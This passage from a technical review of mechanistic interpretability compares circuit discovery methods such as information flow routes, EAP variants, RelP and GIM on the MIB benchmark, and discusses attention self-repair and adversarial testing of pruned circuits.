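where $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges. A perfect score is 0. If a method recovers nothing until the circuit includes more than half of the edges, $f$ is 0 up to $k = 0.5$ and the benchmark draws a straight line from there to 1 at $k = 1$. The area is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is close to what random circuits score.

CMD mainly reflects large circuits. A method that recovered nothing with 5% of the edges but everything with 10% would score 0.075. In Llama 3.1 8B, even 5% is about 80,000 edges, so a good score doesn't mean the method finds a circuit small enough for a person to read.

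A second score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under $f$ itself, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 if a method leaves out components that work against the right answer.

Mueller and colleagues had to adapt information flow routes because their circuits have no token positions. They use the ALTI rule to compare the output of an earlier component with the total input of a later one, and they scale the scores so that those entering each component sum to 1. They then build the circuit backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.

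This version leaves out much of the original method. Ferrando and Voita score an attention edge by what one token contributes to another through a particular head, while the adapted score measures only how much of the residual stream came from each earlier component. All the heads in a layer read the same stream, so the edges from a given earlier component to those heads get the same score.

The scaling also tends to give higher scores to edges into early layers. In GPT-2 small, a head in the second layer has 14 incoming edges with an average score of 0.07, while a head in the last layer has 144 with an average of 0.007. Once the search reaches the early layers, it may use much of its budget there, regardless of how much those layers affect the answer.

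### The scores for information flow routes

The table gives CMD scores on the public test set. In the "EAP, averages" column, EAP chose the edges using each component's average activation instead of its value on the counterfactual prompt. Mueller and colleagues could not run exact patching on the larger models within their one-week limit.

| Task and model | Random | Routes | EAP, averages | EAP-IG-inputs | Exact patching |
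|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 | – |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 | – |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.06 | – |
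| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 | – |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.04 | – |
| ARC (easy), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.11 | – |
| ARC (challenge), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.22 | – |

EAP-IG-inputs beat the routes in all 11 rows, usually by a wide margin. The routes did worse than random circuits in three rows and only 0.02 or 0.03 better in two more. Mueller and colleagues describe the routes as significantly better than random in most cases, which is generous for results this close. The routes did best on arithmetic.

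On a private test set with new examples, the routes again did worse than random on IOI in Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1. They did better than random on the harder ARC questions, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.75 for random (lower is better).

The IOI score for Llama 3.1 is especially poor. A CMD above 0.75 is possible only if $f$ falls below 0 or rises above 2 at some circuit size. The CPR was 0.09, while a method that recovers nothing until the last step would score 0.25, so $f$ must have been negative at some sizes. With some of these circuits, the model favoured the right name less than it did when every component came from the counterfactual prompt.

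Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, reached a similar conclusion when they entered a competition based on MIB. They combined several circuit discovery methods by averaging their edge scores, but left out information flow routes because including them gave clearly weaker results than EAP-IG-inputs alone. Their best entry averaged three versions of EAP with a slower method that learns which edges to prune. It raised the average CPR over three combinations of task and model from 1.59 to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03.

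### Why the routes score badly

Part of the gap arises because information flow routes are designed to include everything that contributed to a prediction, while the benchmark score depends only on the edges that distinguish the original prompt from the counterfactual. For IOI, the counterfactual replaces the second "John" with a third name and keeps the rest of the sentence the same. An edge that carries the same grammatical information in both prompts has no effect when patched, so including it counts toward the edge limit without improving the score.

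EAP with average activations gives a rough idea of how much this mismatch matters, because it chooses edges without the counterfactual activations but the benchmark still tests its circuits with them. Its mean CMD over the 11 rows is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for EAP with counterfactual activations and 0.61 for the routes. The mismatch therefore worsens CMD, but it explains only a small part of the routes' deficit.

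Frozen attention does not seem to be the main cause either. Arora and colleagues tested RelP, the relevance propagation method they apply to neurons, on the same benchmark. RelP also freezes attention weights and normalisation, but it works backwards from the difference between the two answers' logits. Its average CMD on the five Llama 3.1 tasks was 0.08, the same as EAP's. The routes averaged 0.59 and random circuits 0.74. Arora and colleagues reported the best of the RelP variants they tried, which may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

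The most likely causes are therefore the lack of a target output and the way the search builds the circuit. The ALTI rule measures how much a component adds to the residual stream, regardless of whether the addition raises or lowers the correct answer's logit. RelP distinguishes the two cases because it uses the gradient of a chosen output.

The routes did much better on a model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to carry out IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance. They measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. The routes scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG-inputs, while EAP-IG-activations was best at 0.81. Exact patching scored only 0.28. This result comes from a single small model, but it shows that ALTI scores can contain useful information about a circuit even without a target.

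MIB also doesn't test which input tokens the model used, because its circuits combine all positions. Jin and colleagues' token-replacement tests come closer to answering that question, but they didn't include information flow routes. The low MIB scores are strong evidence against using the adapted routes to choose heads and MLPs for a task, but they provide much less evidence about token-to-token graphs.

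The routes still have the advantage of not needing a counterfactual prompt, although gradient methods can also work without one. Arora and colleagues used RelP to explain verb agreement with only the original sentences. They measured each neuron's contribution relative to zero instead of relative to its value on a matched sentence. The resulting circuits were more faithful than those from integrated gradients and needed fewer neurons. RelP used one backward pass, compared with ten in their integrated-gradients runs.

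### When patching gives the wrong answer

Patching is an imperfect standard for judging the routes because its results depend on the counterfactual prompt, as the greater-than experiments showed. But omitting a matched prompt also has a drawback, because Chen and colleagues needed one to identify the layer-0 components that received high credit whether or not the model was doing the task.

Even exact patching can give a poor circuit. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, the circuit it found had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs, which only approximates the same effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because exact patching was so slow that they had to use fewer examples. They also point out that it changes one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. If either of two edges can supply the information for an answer, patching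 only one has no effect, so both appear unimportant.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect within a single attention head, called attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and both have a value of 1. If we remove one attention score, the softmax moves all the weight to the other position, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores.

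Gradients have the same problem. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, $g_j$ the change in the logit per unit of that weight, and $a_j$ the attention score. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

where $z$ is the logit. If all positions with large weights have the same effect on the logit, the differences are zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. EAP then gives little credit to the components that built the queries and keys, even though they determined where the head attended.

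Edin and colleagues found cases that met their criteria for self-repair in every input they examined. The average number of cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset.

Their correction recomputes the softmax with smoother weights during the backward pass. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and only the first two support the answer, each with $g = 1$. For the first position, the formula gives a gradient of 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098. Dividing the attention scores by 2 before the softmax changes the weights to about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, which raises the formula's result to about 0.042, so the first position gets about four times as much credit.

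This correction is one of three in their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). The second holds the divisor in layer normalisation constant. Otherwise, removing a component shortens the vector, and normalisation amplifies what remains, hiding part of the removal's effect. The third halves the gradient where the model multiplies two values that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but the input times the unhalved gradient is 360.

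GIM takes about as long as EAP, while the integrated-gradients runs took around half a day per dataset on one GPU. GIM's average CPR on MIB was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.40 for information flow routes and 0.27 for random circuits. On CMD, GIM and EAP-IG-inputs both averaged 0.07. Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it ranks edges by absolute score, so a method that correctly finds components working against the answer adds them to its circuit, which can lower $f$ and worsen the score. This flaw doesn't explain the poor CMD results of information flow routes, which never give negative scores and also did poorly on CPR.

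The same backward pass can score input tokens. Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other gradient methods on seven models and six text classification datasets. GIM was the most faithful for most combinations of model and dataset, although AttnLRP beat it in several. They tested no flow-graph methods.

Flow graphs avoid one of these errors because they never change the attention scores. In the example with two identical values, a graph with frozen attention gives each position half of the credit for the head's output. But it gives the queries and keys no credit, so it does not solve the problem that GIM addresses.

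### Testing a pruned graph against an adversary

A circuit can reproduce the model's answer under one kind of patching and fail under another. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give an example from a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, each a matrix that reads one direction and writes another, and searched for the parts needed to close a bracket. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547.

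They pruned the graph by switching off all the parts that seemed unnecessary, and the 14 that remained still predicted ">". The pruned graph was small enough to read, with a clear route from the opening bracket through the third attention layer to the output. But it failed completely when an adversary chose how strongly to switch off each of the other parts to make the prediction as bad as possible.

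If the discarded parts had no role, switching off any combination of them should have left the prediction intact. Pruning against the adversary from the start gave a graph of 158 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the smaller graph showed some important routes but gave a very incomplete account of the computation.

The simpler masking can also make a part that the model needs look unimportant. When the researchers removed the relevant outputs of the second attention layer from the full model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the larger graph lowered the probability to 0.021 with adversarial masking but left it at almost 1 with the simpler masking.

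An adversary may also be too strict, since it can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. The example comes from one prompt, and its parts are pieces of weight matrices rather than edges between tokens, but the same risk applies to any pruned graph. MIB patches everything outside a circuit at once with values from one counterfactual prompt, and Manvi and Tajreen compared their routes only with random sets of edges, so neither test can rule out this kind of failure.
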